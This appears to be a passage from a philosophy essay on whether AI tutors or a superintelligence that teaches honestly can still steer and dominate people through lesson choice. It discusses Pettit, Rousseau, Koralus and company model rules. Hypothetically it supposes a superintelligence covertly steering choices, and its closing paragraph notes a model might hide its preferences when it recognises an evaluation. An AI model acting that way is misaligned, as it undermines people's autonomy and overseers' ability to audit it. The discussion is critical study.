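The first premise is hard to deny, because a lesson has a choice architecture of its own. AI tutors already make many of these decisions automatically, including which task comes next and what feedback the pupil gets. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) points out that pupils drift towards accepting help if the hint button is prominent or if hints appear by default after repeated errors. If they have to ask for a hint, more of the decision stays with them. Each hint is trivial, but the situation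 comes up so often that it affects how much pupils rely on the system.

The trials give some support to the second premise. Participants weren't told what to choose, but the investment simulator led German students to put more money into the risky fund, and the lesson on flood risks may have made people offer less for insurance.

Hertwig and Ryall's model contains only one boost, so they couldn't use it to examine this problem. Real designers have many to choose from, and two groups of researchers have disagreed about which one to use.

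### What should a woman know about breast screening?

The disagreement began with an infographic about mammograms that shows what happens to 200 women with and without screening. Bovens uses it to question whether public health bodies should always make people as competent as possible.

| Out of 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Have treatment for breast cancer and survive | 12 | 8 |
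| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
| Have a harmless cancer and never find out | 0 | 3 |

Screening saves one woman's life and leads three others to have treatment they didn't need. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the infographic. The NHS leaflet gives those two figures in words, and adds that screening saves about 1,300 lives a year nationwide and leads about 4,000 women to have unnecessary treatment. But the infographic also lets readers work out that 11 of the 12 survivors would have survived without screening. Eight of them would have been treated successfully later, and three never needed treatment.

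Bovens wonders whether the NHS feared that this would put women off, although there is no direct evidence that it had this fear. If one in ten of the women who now attend stayed away, and they were typical of the rest, about 130 more women would die each year and about 400 would avoid needless treatment. Bovens accepts that health communicators must tell the truth, but they also want to save lives. If the clearest presentation would lead to more deaths, Bovens suggests that they might "boost a bit less".

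Hertwig and colleagues reply that the infographic is itself incomplete because it leaves out false positives, healthy women whom the test wrongly flags and who may then suffer anxiety and further medical procedures. These women are among the other 185, for whom the infographic's figures show no difference. Hertwig and colleagues want women to be fully informed, including about needless diagnosis and treatment. They think it unwise to leave the trade-off to a medical industry with vested interests, or to designers who overlook how much women's preferences differ.

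Telling women about false positives would probably put more of them off screening. Hertwig and colleagues want to include this information anyway, because it bears on the decision. Bovens would base the presentation partly on how many women it brought in. Unlike Hertwig and colleagues' proposal, that would be steering, even though every word would be true.

However, the aim of fully informing people doesn't determine what to tell them. A woman might also want to know how the benefit varies with age and family history, how unpleasant the treatment is, or how likely she is to die of something else first. No leaflet has room for everything, and each addition would change some women's minds.

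Someone also has to pick the measure. The figures in the table show that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by a quarter, that it saves 1 woman in 200, and that 11 of 12 survivors would have survived anyway. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a classic finding that patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when doctors give its survival rate instead of its mortality rate. A course on medical statistics could teach people to convert one measure into another, but it would still have to start with one of them, and learners might keep thinking in terms of that one.

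Both sides of the dispute are therefore deciding what counts as being informed. Hertwig and colleagues have the more respectful reason for their answer, but whichever answer a health service adopts will affect how many women attend.

### Two honest courses

Suppose a million people are about to retire, and each must decide whether to keep their savings as a lump sum or buy an annuity, which turns savings into a guaranteed income for life. A superintelligence can offer them either of two courses. Both are accurate and cover the same facts, and people who take them do equally well on a test of understanding. Course A opens with retired people who outlived their savings, while course B opens with retired people who suddenly needed a lot of money. If 60 percent of people buy an annuity after course A and 40 percent do after course B, the superintelligence's choice of course changes the number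 of buyers by 200,000.

If everyone takes course A, 600,000 people buy annuities, and if everyone takes course B, 400,000 do. The superintelligence has no educational reason to prefer either course, so whatever it uses to break the tie determines whether 200,000 more people buy annuities. It may also have caused the tie through its choice of test questions. If the test had asked more about living to a great age, course A might have come out ahead.

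A designer wouldn't have to be superintelligent to foresee this. An education ministry could do it today by trying each course on 1,000 people, which would measure the 20-point gap to within about 4 points. The objection's third premise is therefore already plausible for averages.

What a superintelligence could add is foresight about each person. Suppose the million people divide up like this:

| What the person would do | Share of people |
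|---|---|
| Buy an annuity after either course | 30% |
| Buy one only after course A | 30% |
| Buy one only after course B | 10% |
| Not buy one after either course | 30% |

These shares fit the averages, since 30 + 30 = 60 percent buy after course A and 30 + 10 = 40 percent after course B. A designer that knew which group each person was in could assign the courses so that as many as 700,000 people bought annuities, or as few as 300,000. It would then control 400,000 choices instead of 200,000, even though everyone still took an honest course of the same quality.

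A defender of boosting might say that truly competent people would make the same decision after either course, so the gap only shows that both courses are too short. This is probably right for some people. Someone who bought an annuity because the opening example stuck in her mind might choose differently after a longer course that made her weigh both risks. But other people may have no settled view about whether security matters more to them than flexibility, and learning more about annuities would not give them one. The order of the lessons may then determine what they choose, however competent they are.

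### When does teaching become governing?

Whether the superintelligence in this example governs the million people depends on what governing requires. On one account, it requires interfering with people's options. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines interference as removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A penalty counts as replacing an option, because criticising the government and keeping your job is a different option from criticising it and losing your job. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom from interference to a set of doors that must all be open, including those a person has no wish to go through.

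On this account, neither honest advice nor a default that people can easily change governs them. A voluntary course is a kind of offer, and Pettit (2024) argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that an offer people can refuse only adds to their options. (An offer they couldn't refuse would reduce their freedom even if they welcomed it, which counts against compulsory courses.) The superintelligence with its two annuity courses would therefore govern nobody, even if it gave each person whichever course would lead to the choice it preferred. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the superintelligence would be deciding what 400,000 people did with their savings.

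One response is to count more things as misrepresentation. Capasso argues in *Manipulation as digital invasion* that manipulators don't need to lie, because they can use correct arguments or a lot of information to push people towards the action the manipulators prefer. On this view, a designer that assigned the annuity courses in order to sell annuities would be manipulating people, but it would not be if it had assigned the same courses by tossing a coin. The difference is why it chose the courses, and an account of governing could be based directly on that.

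That account treats governing as steering. An employer who sets a pension default at 6 percent so that staff will save 6 percent is governing them, while one who leaves the payroll software on its original setting is not. For a boost, we can ask whether the designer would have picked the same course if it had predicted the opposite choices. If so, it foresaw people's choices but didn't pick the course to produce them, just as a dentist foresees pain but doesn't drill to cause it. The objection's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from its premises, because a designer can select a curriculum knowing its results without selecting it for those results.

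But a designer that cared about people would find this hard to keep up. Suppose it foresaw that course A would lead 50,000 people to buy annuities they would later regret. It would be negligent if it ignored this, and it would be steering if it switched to course B for that reason. A health service that knew one leaflet would lead to 130 more deaths a year would face the same dilemma. Hertwig and colleagues would answer that the women themselves should make the trade-off. That is a good answer for women with clear priorities, but less helpful for those whose priorities depend on which leaflet they read.

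Steering someone also isn't enough to govern them. A friend who recommends a film chooses her words to get you to see it, but she doesn't govern you, because she has no power over you. You can ignore her, ask someone else, or stop taking her advice if the film is bad.

Pettit himself understands unfreedom as domination, which means being under the power of someone who can interfere in your choices at will, whether or not they ever do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea arose as a corrective to theories like Berlin's. Pettit describes an employer who could fire staff for speaking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time, so they speak freely only because the employer permits it. To use Berlin's image, all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI, using the traditional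 example of a slave whose kind master never interferes.

For Pettit, domination matters most when it affects basic liberties, such as managing your own affairs, speaking, moving house or making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Adults have little reason to fear or defer to a schoolteacher whom parents, inspectors and colleagues can challenge. But a superintelligence that supplied most of people's teaching and information could misrepresent almost anything to them at will, so on Pettit's account it would dominate them even if every lesson it taught was honest.

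This still doesn't strictly cover the annuity courses, because if choosing between two honest courses isn't interference, the power to choose between them isn't a power to interfere. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) has a definition that fits better. One agent dominates another if it has enough power over the other's information or circumstances to get them to choose whatever it wants, regardless of their own values. By this standard, the superintelligence that could predict each person would dominate the 400,000 whose decision depended on the course, at least for that decision, but not the 600,000 who would do the same thing after either course.

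The three accounts give different answers about familiar kinds of influence:

| Influence | Is it interference? | Is it steering? | Is it domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension default that staff can easily change | No | Yes, if the employer chose it to raise saving | Only if nobody can check the employer's power |
| Honest advice from a friend | No | Often | No |
| Honest advice from a superintelligence that supplies most information | No | Yes, if it chose the advice for its result | Yes |
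| Honest, voluntary course from the same superintelligence | No | Yes, if it chose the course for its result | Yes |

Domination depends more on who the designer is and what restrains it than on the method it uses. So a nudge that voters control, such as a default, may dominate people less than a boost from a designer nobody controls. Someone who asks a spouse to plan healthy meals is still making their own decisions, and Bovens thinks citizens can license an elected government to nudge them in much the same way. Capasso similarly holds that interference needn't dominate people if they can check and counter it.

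Whether domination by a friendly superintelligence would be bad is a further question. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that it would be, because even the pets of kind owners are not free. Luck points out that the same reasoning would give us reason to hope there is no God, since people couldn't overrule or remove even a good God who was all-powerful. Anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

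The comparison suggests that people might reasonably accept domination if they benefited enough, but it doesn't show that they would be free of domination. It also depends on God being good by definition. People would have to judge a superintelligence's goodness from evidence, and the superintelligence might have taught them how to interpret that evidence.

Some designers might be unable to want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that an AI with such limits built in would be a real agent. Luck replies that a decent person can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and is no less of an agent for it. This seems right, but such a designer could still have a harmless preference for annuities, and hundreds of thousands of people might buy them because of that preference.

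If governing means holding power over which choices people make, it is closer to domination than to interference or steering, because a designer can hold power without using it. But by that definition every parent, teacher and persuasive friend governs someone. To be useful, the definition must also require that the power is large and that the people subject to it have no effective way to check it.

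### The tutor who gives no orders

Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a teacher with this kind of power in *Emile*, his 1762 book on education. Emile's tutor rarely tells him what to do, but controls his surroundings so thoroughly that the boy, while doing as he likes, wants only what the tutor intends. The tutor should foresee every step the boy takes and everything he says. Rousseau thought this would control a child more completely than orders would, because a child who feels free sees nothing to resist.

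Emile learns to read in this way. His family and friends send him short notes inviting him to dinners and boat trips, and there isn't always someone around to read them to him. After missing a few treats, he tries to work out the notes himself. Nobody makes him learn, and he gains a skill he can use for the rest of his life.

Rousseau also tells a less innocent story about another boy, who insisted on going out whenever he pleased. Rousseau let him go alone, but had arranged the outing beforehand with the father's consent. The boy heard neighbours remark on his naughtiness, and other children teased him. A friend of Rousseau's, whom the boy didn't know, followed him and brought him home within half an hour. The boy was ashamed of himself and never threatened to go out alone again. He believed he had found out for himself why he shouldn't.

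Rousseau recommended all this because he thought it made children more competent. A boy who is always told what to do leaves the thinking to his teacher. He never learns the signs of rain, because he knows the teacher is watching the clouds. Rousseau thought a child who seemed to be in charge of himself would have to observe and reason, even if the teacher had planned what he would find.

The staged walk was interference, because it misrepresented what happens to boys who go out alone. The invitations were real, so they weren't interference, but the tutor intended a particular result. In both cases the tutor could have arranged things differently whenever he liked, and the child couldn't stop him. Pettit notes that people can be dominated without knowing it, which fits Emile.

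Pettit contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real evil is subordination, or being someone's social inferior. As Pettit describes it, people can be subordinate only to another human being, and only if they are in some way aware of that person's greater power. If so, a pupil who never noticed his tutor's power would not be subordinate to him, and nobody could be subordinate to an AI. Kolodny's view may explain what is wrong with caste and bondage, but it is poorly suited to explaining what is wrong with control that works by going unnoticed.

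Emile's lessons wouldn't count as boosts under Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's definition, because the tutor hides his aims. A superintelligence could be much more open, telling people that a course was about annuities, what it covered and how long it would take. But they still wouldn't know why it had made the decision that mattered, which was to give them course A instead of course B.

Defenders of liberal education reply that even if a curriculum influences pupils at first, a good education equips them to reject their teachers later. Once Emile can read, he can read books that his tutor dislikes. He could even read *Emile* and discover how his tutor had managed him. Many people have used what they learned at a religious school to argue themselves out of the religion.

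This reply is strong when the teachers are human, because they can't predict which pupils will rebel or over what. A superintelligence might be able to predict this. It could then teach people to spot false statistics, which it never used, without teaching them to ask why a course begins where it does, so they would be good at criticizing others but not at questioning the superintelligence's own influence.

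Prediction alone doesn't defeat the liberal reply, though. If a superintelligence foresees that a lesson will lead people to reject its advice, and teaches the lesson anyway, their judgement has decided the outcome. The reply fails only if the designer chooses lessons according to whether people will object to it afterwards.

Pupils also need to be able to act on their objections. *Digital Domination* takes up Pettit's idea of "antipower", the power people can exercise in return over those who govern them. A retiree who noticed that the annuity course was slanted would have some antipower if she could get it changed or take another one. If she could do neither, she would understand her situation better than Emile did but have no more control over it.

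### How far up does the influence go?

People could choose for themselves which of the annuity courses to take. But somebody might then teach them how to choose a course, and would have to design that lesson too, and so on without end. If the designer had as much influence at each new level as at the one before, boosting would never reduce the designer's power.

In the invented example, its influence shrinks quickly. Suppose people pick their own course, and the designer can only choose between two lessons on how to pick one. After one lesson 60 percent pick course A, and after the other 40 percent do. The share of people who end up buying annuities is then either

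0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

or

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent

The designer's decision now changes 40,000 choices instead of 200,000. With another level above that, it would change 8,000. The levels could therefore continue forever and still give the designer very little influence, because people's own decisions at each level reduce it.

The dilution is slower if the designer can predict each person. Suppose that at every level 40 percent of people would respond differently to the two lessons, as in the earlier table, and that being easy to sway at one level doesn't make someone easier to sway at another. To control a person's final choice, the designer must be able to sway them at every level in between.

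| What the designer chooses | Choices moved, same lesson for everyone | Choices moved, lesson fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| The annuity course | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| A lesson on choosing a course | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| A lesson on choosing that lesson | 8,000 | 64,000 |

With only two lessons to choose from at each level, the designer cannot influence most people by the third level. But a superintelligence could write thousands of honest lessons. If at each level it could find one that would sway almost anyone, the figures in the last column would all approach a million, and moving up a level would no longer weaken its influence.

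General skills also affect more decisions than a default does. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites a study in which automatic enrolment raised new employees' participation in retirement plans from 49 to 86 percent. For a million employees, that would change 370,000 choices, all about joining a retirement plan. A lesson in weighing risks might shift any one decision by only 2 percentage points, but if a million people each used it in 50 decisions, it would change a million choices.

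A curriculum should at least be easier to criticise than a default, because it has to set out its content. In the dispute about breast screening, for example, anyone with some statistical training could notice that the infographic left out false positives, and Hertwig and colleagues did. Such criticism works because everyone sees the same infographic. If each woman got a lesson written for her alone, a critic could check every lesson without finding an error. The slant would lie in who got which lesson, and only someone who could compare many lessons and knew how each woman would have responded to the others could see it.

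Human teachers also influence people in different directions, so much of their influence cancels out. Suppose 1,000 schools each taught 1,000 retired people, and each school chose between the annuity courses independently, with equal odds. The number buying annuities would then usually fall within about 6,000 of 500,000. A single designer that gave everyone the same course would move the number 100,000 away from 500,000. Real schools copy one another and follow fashions, so their influence would cancel out less, but they would have to agree almost completely to match the single designer's effect.

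Someone could object that the schools might conspire. Kolodny raises a general version of this objection against Pettit: other people could always join forces against you, so everyone seems to be dominated all the time. Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that has power over you from the mere possibility that such an agent might form. A thousand separate schools are only a possible threat until they organise, whereas a superintelligence that taught everyone would already be a single agent and would know what it could do.

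To have this much power, a designer would need more than perfect foresight. It would also need to be free to decide who learned what, and its pupils would need to have nowhere else to learn. If it had to teach everyone the same course, it could change no more choices than a ministry that had run a good pilot study. A superintelligence could meet all three conditions. Teaching people how to choose their lessons would then protect them no better than letting them opt out of a default that it knew they would keep.

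## What would let a superintelligence teach people without steering them?

It would be hard to stop a superintelligence from predicting how people will respond to its lessons, and stopping it might make it a worse teacher, since any tutor has to guess what a pupil will understand. Most proposals would instead limit what it can use those predictions for, or let the people it teaches make some of the decisions.

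### Choosing lessons by what people learn

One possible limit is a rule that the designer must teach whatever makes people most competent and ignore what they later choose. We can check whether it follows the rule by applying the earlier test for steering and asking whether it would teach the same course if people then chose the opposite.

Suppose a designer scores each course c like this:

score(c) = K(c) + λ × Y(c)

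K(c) is people's average mark on a test of understanding after course c, and Y(c) is the percentage who then buy an annuity. The weight λ (lambda) is how much the designer cares about annuity sales, so it is 0 for a designer that ignores people's choices. In this version of the retirement example, people average 80 marks after course A and 78 after course B. As before, 60 percent buy an annuity after course A and 40 percent after course B. To run the test, we swap the two annuity forecasts, so that the designer expects course B to sell more annuities.

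| Designer | Score for course A | Score for course B | Course it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, either forecast | 80 | 78 | A |
| λ = 0.2, original forecasts | 92 | 86 | A |
| λ = 0.2, swapped forecasts | 88 | 90 | B |
| λ = 0.05, original forecasts | 83 | 80 | A |
| λ = 0.05, swapped forecasts | 82 | 81 | A |

The designer with a λ of 0.2 switches courses, which shows that it was steering. The designer with a λ of 0.05 also cares about sales but passes the test, because its preference is too weak to outweigh two marks. To catch it, we would have to repeat the test with courses closer in quality. We would also have to make the designer believe the false forecasts, which might be impossible with a superintelligence. It would be safer to build the system so that the part that picks courses never receives forecasts of people's choices.

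Even a designer that passed every test would need a way to choose between equally good courses. If it tossed a coin for each person, nobody would be steering, but the decisions of the 400,000 people for whom the course makes a difference would be left to chance. The designer could still influence the result through the courses it wrote. If it drew at random from ten equally good courses, nine like course A and one like course B, 58 percent of people would buy annuities instead of 50 percent.

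The choice of test also affects which course looks better. Suppose people who take course A score 90 on questions about living to an old age and 70 on questions about sudden expenses, and people who take course B do the reverse. If 60 percent of the questions are about old age, course A scores higher, 82 to 78. If 40 percent are, course B scores higher by the same margin. An independent exam board could write the test, as happens in many school systems. The board would have the same discretion over the mix of questions, but it would have to publish one test for everyone, and people could argue about it.

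A designer that ignored people's choices would also miss signs that a course was doing harm. It could check for regret instead by asking people two years later whether they would decide the same way again, which would favour neither annuities nor lump sums. But a superintelligence that had influenced the decision could probably also influence how people felt about it afterwards.

### Letting people nudge themselves

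Another approach is to teach people how nudges work and let them choose which to use. Reijula and Hertwig (2022) argue in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* that people can turn many government nudges into self-nudges. Someone who wants to read more in the evening might leave a book on the pillow and the phone in the kitchen. The designer doesn't need to know the person's goals, and the person can move the phone back at any time.

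A superintelligence could still influence people through its choice of which self-nudges to suggest. If it offered twelve easy ways to arrange a bank account for saving and one for spending, more people would probably save. Self-nudging therefore gives people more control over whether they use a nudge than over which nudges they think of.

Bovens argues that if nudging yourself increases your abilities, so does asking someone else to nudge you. People do this when they choose a restaurant or an employer because its meals make it easier to eat well. By the same reasoning, someone could ask a superintelligence to nudge them. But ordinary requests of this kind have safeguards that people hardly notice. A man who asks his wife to keep sweets out of the house already had that goal before she began to help. He can see what she is doing, and if he tells her to stop, she probably will.

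A licence to a superintelligence would need to reproduce these safeguards deliberately. The goal would have to be the person's own, not one the superintelligence had persuaded them to adopt so that it could get the licence. The licence would also have to be fairly specific, such as "hide shopping adverts until I have saved for a deposit", because "do what is good for me" would let the superintelligence decide almost everything.

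A licence that lets an AI nudge people should also expire unless they renew it. Suppose 1,000 people grant such a licence, and 200 later come to dislike the nudging. If the licence runs until cancelled and only half of the 200 cancel, the AI will go on nudging 100 people who don't want it to. An expiring licence would stop the nudging for those 100 even if they did nothing. Some of the 800 satisfied people will forget to renew, but they can do so as soon as they miss the help.

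People also need to see how the AI uses its permission to influence them. Koralus points out that personalised nudges, like personalised lessons, are hard for the public to criticise. In the extreme case, the only thing everyone would see is a notice that their AI may contain nudges in the public interest, which would be of little use. Detailed records of every nudge would be better, but few people would read them, so an independent auditor would probably need to compare different people's records.

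Koralus also asks who would pay for an AI that showed them a gruesome warning whenever they wanted a soda. Some dieters might, but an AI that gave such warnings to people who would never have asked for them would be working for somebody else.

### Asking questions instead of recommending

Self-nudging and licences are most useful to people who already know what they want. Koralus proposes that AI ask people questions instead of recommending answers, which could also help those who don't yet know what they want.

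People may face more complicated decisions than they can handle without AI, but if they use it, they may let someone else's system decide for them, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". Koralus proposes philosophy as a way out of this dilemma, because a good question can change people's minds while leaving the conclusion to them. Suppose you think that knowledge is a true belief that you have good reason to hold. Someone then asks about a person who looks at a watch at noon and sees that it shows noon, but doesn't realise it has stopped. The person's belief is true and they have a good reason for it, but most people don't think it is knowledge, so they change their definition. Koralus argues that the new view is their own, whoever asked the question.

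The aim is "erotetic equilibrium" (erotetic means "to do with questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if you would stick to it whichever relevant question you considered next. You don't have to consider every question, which would take for ever. People enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there is a better dinner somewhere else, but they should be willing to change their minds if a good question comes up.

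Koralus uses this idea to explain what can be wrong with a nudge. Someone in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which is also what they would order after thinking about it. A banner advertising the most popular dish could make them worry about missing out and order that instead. Either choice would be quick, but they would stick with only the fish after further questions about what they wanted.

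The same idea could help with the annuity courses. If a woman would buy an annuity after course A but not after course B, her decision isn't in equilibrium. An AI tutor could ask how she would live if her savings ran out at 90, and how she would pay for a new roof at 70. It would continue until the order of the questions no longer affected her decision.

Koralus compares such an AI to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions in a subject but accepts that they may answer them differently. Students often can't tell what the tutor believes. But Koralus acknowledges that the tutor's own view guides the choice of questions, and that a manipulator can ask questions too. A superintelligence that could foresee where its questions would lead could control people as much by choosing questions as by choosing courses.

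Equilibrium would limit this control but not remove it. People couldn't end up with a view that one obvious question would overturn. But Koralus accepts that a student and tutor can both reach equilibrium and still disagree, so there can be more than one stable answer. If a retiree could settle on either security or flexibility, the order of the questions might determine which.

Koralus's main protection is therefore decentralisation. Each community of inquirers would maintain its own list of questions that a judgement in its field should survive, and people would choose which communities' lists their AI used. They would own their AI, keep their conversations private, and be able to switch to a competitor. A company or government couldn't change the questions a person's AI used without that person's permission.

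Competing AI systems would give people somewhere else to learn, as long as the systems differed. Koralus warns that AI models trained on the same data may share the same weaknesses. If every system in the market came from one superintelligence, people could switch between them without hearing a different view. Koralus offers no experimental evidence that people would prefer an AI that taught them without steering them to one that told them what to do.

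### Keeping skills and values your own

Buijsman and colleagues worry that working with AI can change people's values without their noticing. In one experiment they describe, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI assistant that favoured one side. They tended to adopt its position in their writing and in the opinions they gave researchers afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their own view, and 30 percent when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it.

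On this account, a change of values can be authentic only if people can become aware of it, since otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", meaning features that slow people down enough to reflect. They also want AI to adapt to each person's values, so people don't have to adapt to the AI's.

These two remedies could conflict. An AI that adapted closely to a person's present values would rarely give them a reason to reconsider, though people often improve their values by meeting others who disagree. An AI tutor could instead record what someone said they cared about each year and show them the record when their answers changed. They could then decide whether they had learned something or merely drifted. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well friction supports reflection.

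One suggestion for protecting people's competence is to give them and the AI separate tasks, instead of asking people to correct the AI. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests. This detected more cancers and saved work, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill of reading scans. By contrast, when consultants in another study had a language model write the first draft of a report, the quality of their problem-solving fell by 23 percent.

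Where people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, like the training pilots do. They also suggest warnings when a case is unlike anything in the AI's training data. A separate program could issue these warnings, so people wouldn't have to rely on the AI to report its own weaknesses. But it would only catch unusual cases, and a superintelligence could steer people in ordinary ones too.

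People also gain little from skills they can't safely use. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients who request opioids may be addicted. It can treat painkillers bought for a pet as a sign of addiction. A doctor may notice the mistake, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licences. A superintelligence could teach doctors to question its advice and still control what they did if their employers punished them for not following it.

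### Increasing people's power to affect the world

All the proposals so far restrict how an AI influences people. Another option is to train it to give them more influence of their own. Researchers often measure this with a quantity called empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can affect what happens later:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here, s is the present situation, A is the person's action and S′ is the situation that follows. I is mutual information, the number of bits the action gives about the result. The formula takes the maximum over all the ways the person could act. If four buttons open four different doors, a person who can press any of them has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four open the same door, the person has none. If there are two buttons and each opens the wrong door 10 percent of the time, the person has about 0.53 bits.

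In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. They trained it to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer's next step was uncertain, since that was where the programmer had a decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 percent higher rate.

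This is useful evidence that an AI can learn to leave decisions to people without first learning what they want. But 18 people is a small sample, and preferring an assistant doesn't mean it made them better programmers. People who never write the predictable parts may not learn how those parts work.

Empowerment also measures something different from competence. A saver who can choose among 16 funds has 4 bits of empowerment, whether or not she knows what any of them are, because the formula takes the maximum over all the ways she could act. A lesson about the funds would leave her score unchanged, while adding 16 more funds would raise it to 5 bits and might make her decision harder.

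If the measure counted only what people actually do, an AI that maximised it would have a reason to keep them undecided. Someone who repeatedly chose between two funds by tossing a coin would produce 1 bit per choice. If she learned that one fund almost always suited her and picked it 99 times in 100, she would produce only about 0.08 bits per choice.

The formula also treats all differences between outcomes alike. Choosing among 1,000 colours of wallpaper is worth about 10 bits, and choosing whether to have an operation is worth 1. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids some of these problems because it counts people's chances of achieving their goals, but somebody still has to decide which goals to include.

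### Setting the rules and stepping back

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, considers a different danger, that a superintelligence might help people so precisely that their own efforts stop making any difference. Suppose it wants you to have at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 and gives you $250. That looks like a tiny intervention, but if it had predicted that you would earn nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Compare this with an AI that gives you $1 million whatever it expects you to earn:

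| What you would earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1 million | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as $250, but it leaves you more in control, because every dollar you earn changes the result. A tutor that adjusted its lessons until you bought an annuity would be like the AI that tops you up. A tutor that gave everyone the same lesson, whatever they were likely to choose, would be more like the AI that gives the flat gift.

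Yudkowsky adds that the AI's reasons matter as well as its actions. If it gave you $1 million because it had calculated that you would then have exactly $1,999,750, it would again have chosen the result for you. The counterfactual test for lessons also separates reasons from actions, since two designers can teach identical courses for different reasons.

Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence improve the rules people live by and otherwise leave people alone. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. Courts follow precedent partly because people can plan only if they know how the law will treat them. Yudkowsky notes that people learn to build aeroplanes that fly, instead of praying for gravity to spare them, because they understand that gravity won't adapt to them.

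A superintelligence could teach under fixed rules, for example by publishing a set of courses that was open to everyone and stayed the same for ten years. It could not then fit lessons to each person, and critics would have time to discover how each course was biased. But the courses would be worse for people with unusual needs, and mistakes would take longer to correct. Fixed rules would limit how finely the superintelligence could steer people, but it would still make one very large choice at the start, and it could foresee many of the effects of that choice.

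A superintelligence might not need to have a preference about everything. In an online discussion, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one contributor imagines a superintelligence that would arrange for you to sip your water three seconds earlier if that were even slightly better. The contributor suggests giving it some "slack" instead, so that it doesn't try to bring about its preferred outcome when that outcome depends on people's decisions. It could then predict whether you would buy an annuity without acting on that prediction.

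A more ambitious proposal is for a superintelligence to stop coordinating people's affairs once their communities can govern themselves. It would check whether a community settles its own disputes, manages its own resources and survives without outside help, so it wouldn't have to judge whether each person is wise or generous. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can look after shared fisheries, forests and water for generations under suitable conditions, including clear membership, a say for members in making the rules, and penalties that start small and increase for repeated offences.

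Ending people's reliance on the teacher goes beyond what most boosts do, and it is hard to decide when people are ready. A superintelligence that liked its role, or was too cautious, could always find another weakness to correct. Communities could instead schedule a month without its help, then see what went wrong and decide for themselves when to try again. But a superintelligence that could return whenever it disapproved would still have power over them, even if it stayed away. If it couldn't return, they might have no protection against a less considerate AI.

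### What AI companies tell their models

Two leading AI companies publish rules for how their models should influence people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells its Claude models to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It also tells Claude to treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test covers the model's reasons as well as its methods, so making the influence visible isn't enough. A model that put one retirement course first to sell annuities would probably fail. But a model that did so because it sincerely thought most people should buy annuities might be comfortable saying so, and would then pass.

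Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if people would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may have no wish to learn programming. The constitution also calls for Claude to encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that talks to so many people could affect society far more than any one person. Like Koralus's proposal, the constitution gives weight to what people would accept on reflection. But people who have relied on an AI for years may use judgements they learned from it to decide whether they approve of that reliance.

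OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the definition of a boost. The update also adds default behaviours for doing this.

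The earlier 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* was more explicit about steering. It told models not to steer users toward the models' own agenda, and it counted selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering. That would cover a slanted course in which every sentence was true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, such as choosing between two equally honest courses that lead people to different decisions.

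Both documents leave the company with the final say over the rules. OpenAI's document lets the company set the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the remaining limits. Users can therefore permit a model to nudge them only in ways that OpenAI and the developer allow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but users have to trust that it does. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

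Outsiders could check some of this with the counterfactual test. They could ask a model thousands of times to choose between two retirement courses of similar quality. In half the trials they would tell it that course A leads more people to buy annuities, and in the other half that course B does. If it picked course A 70 percent of the time in the first half and 50 percent in the second, the forecasts would be influencing what it taught. They could repeat the test for vaccines, voting and subscriptions to the company's own products. A model that recognised the test might hide its preferences, so they would need to make the requests look like ordinary work.
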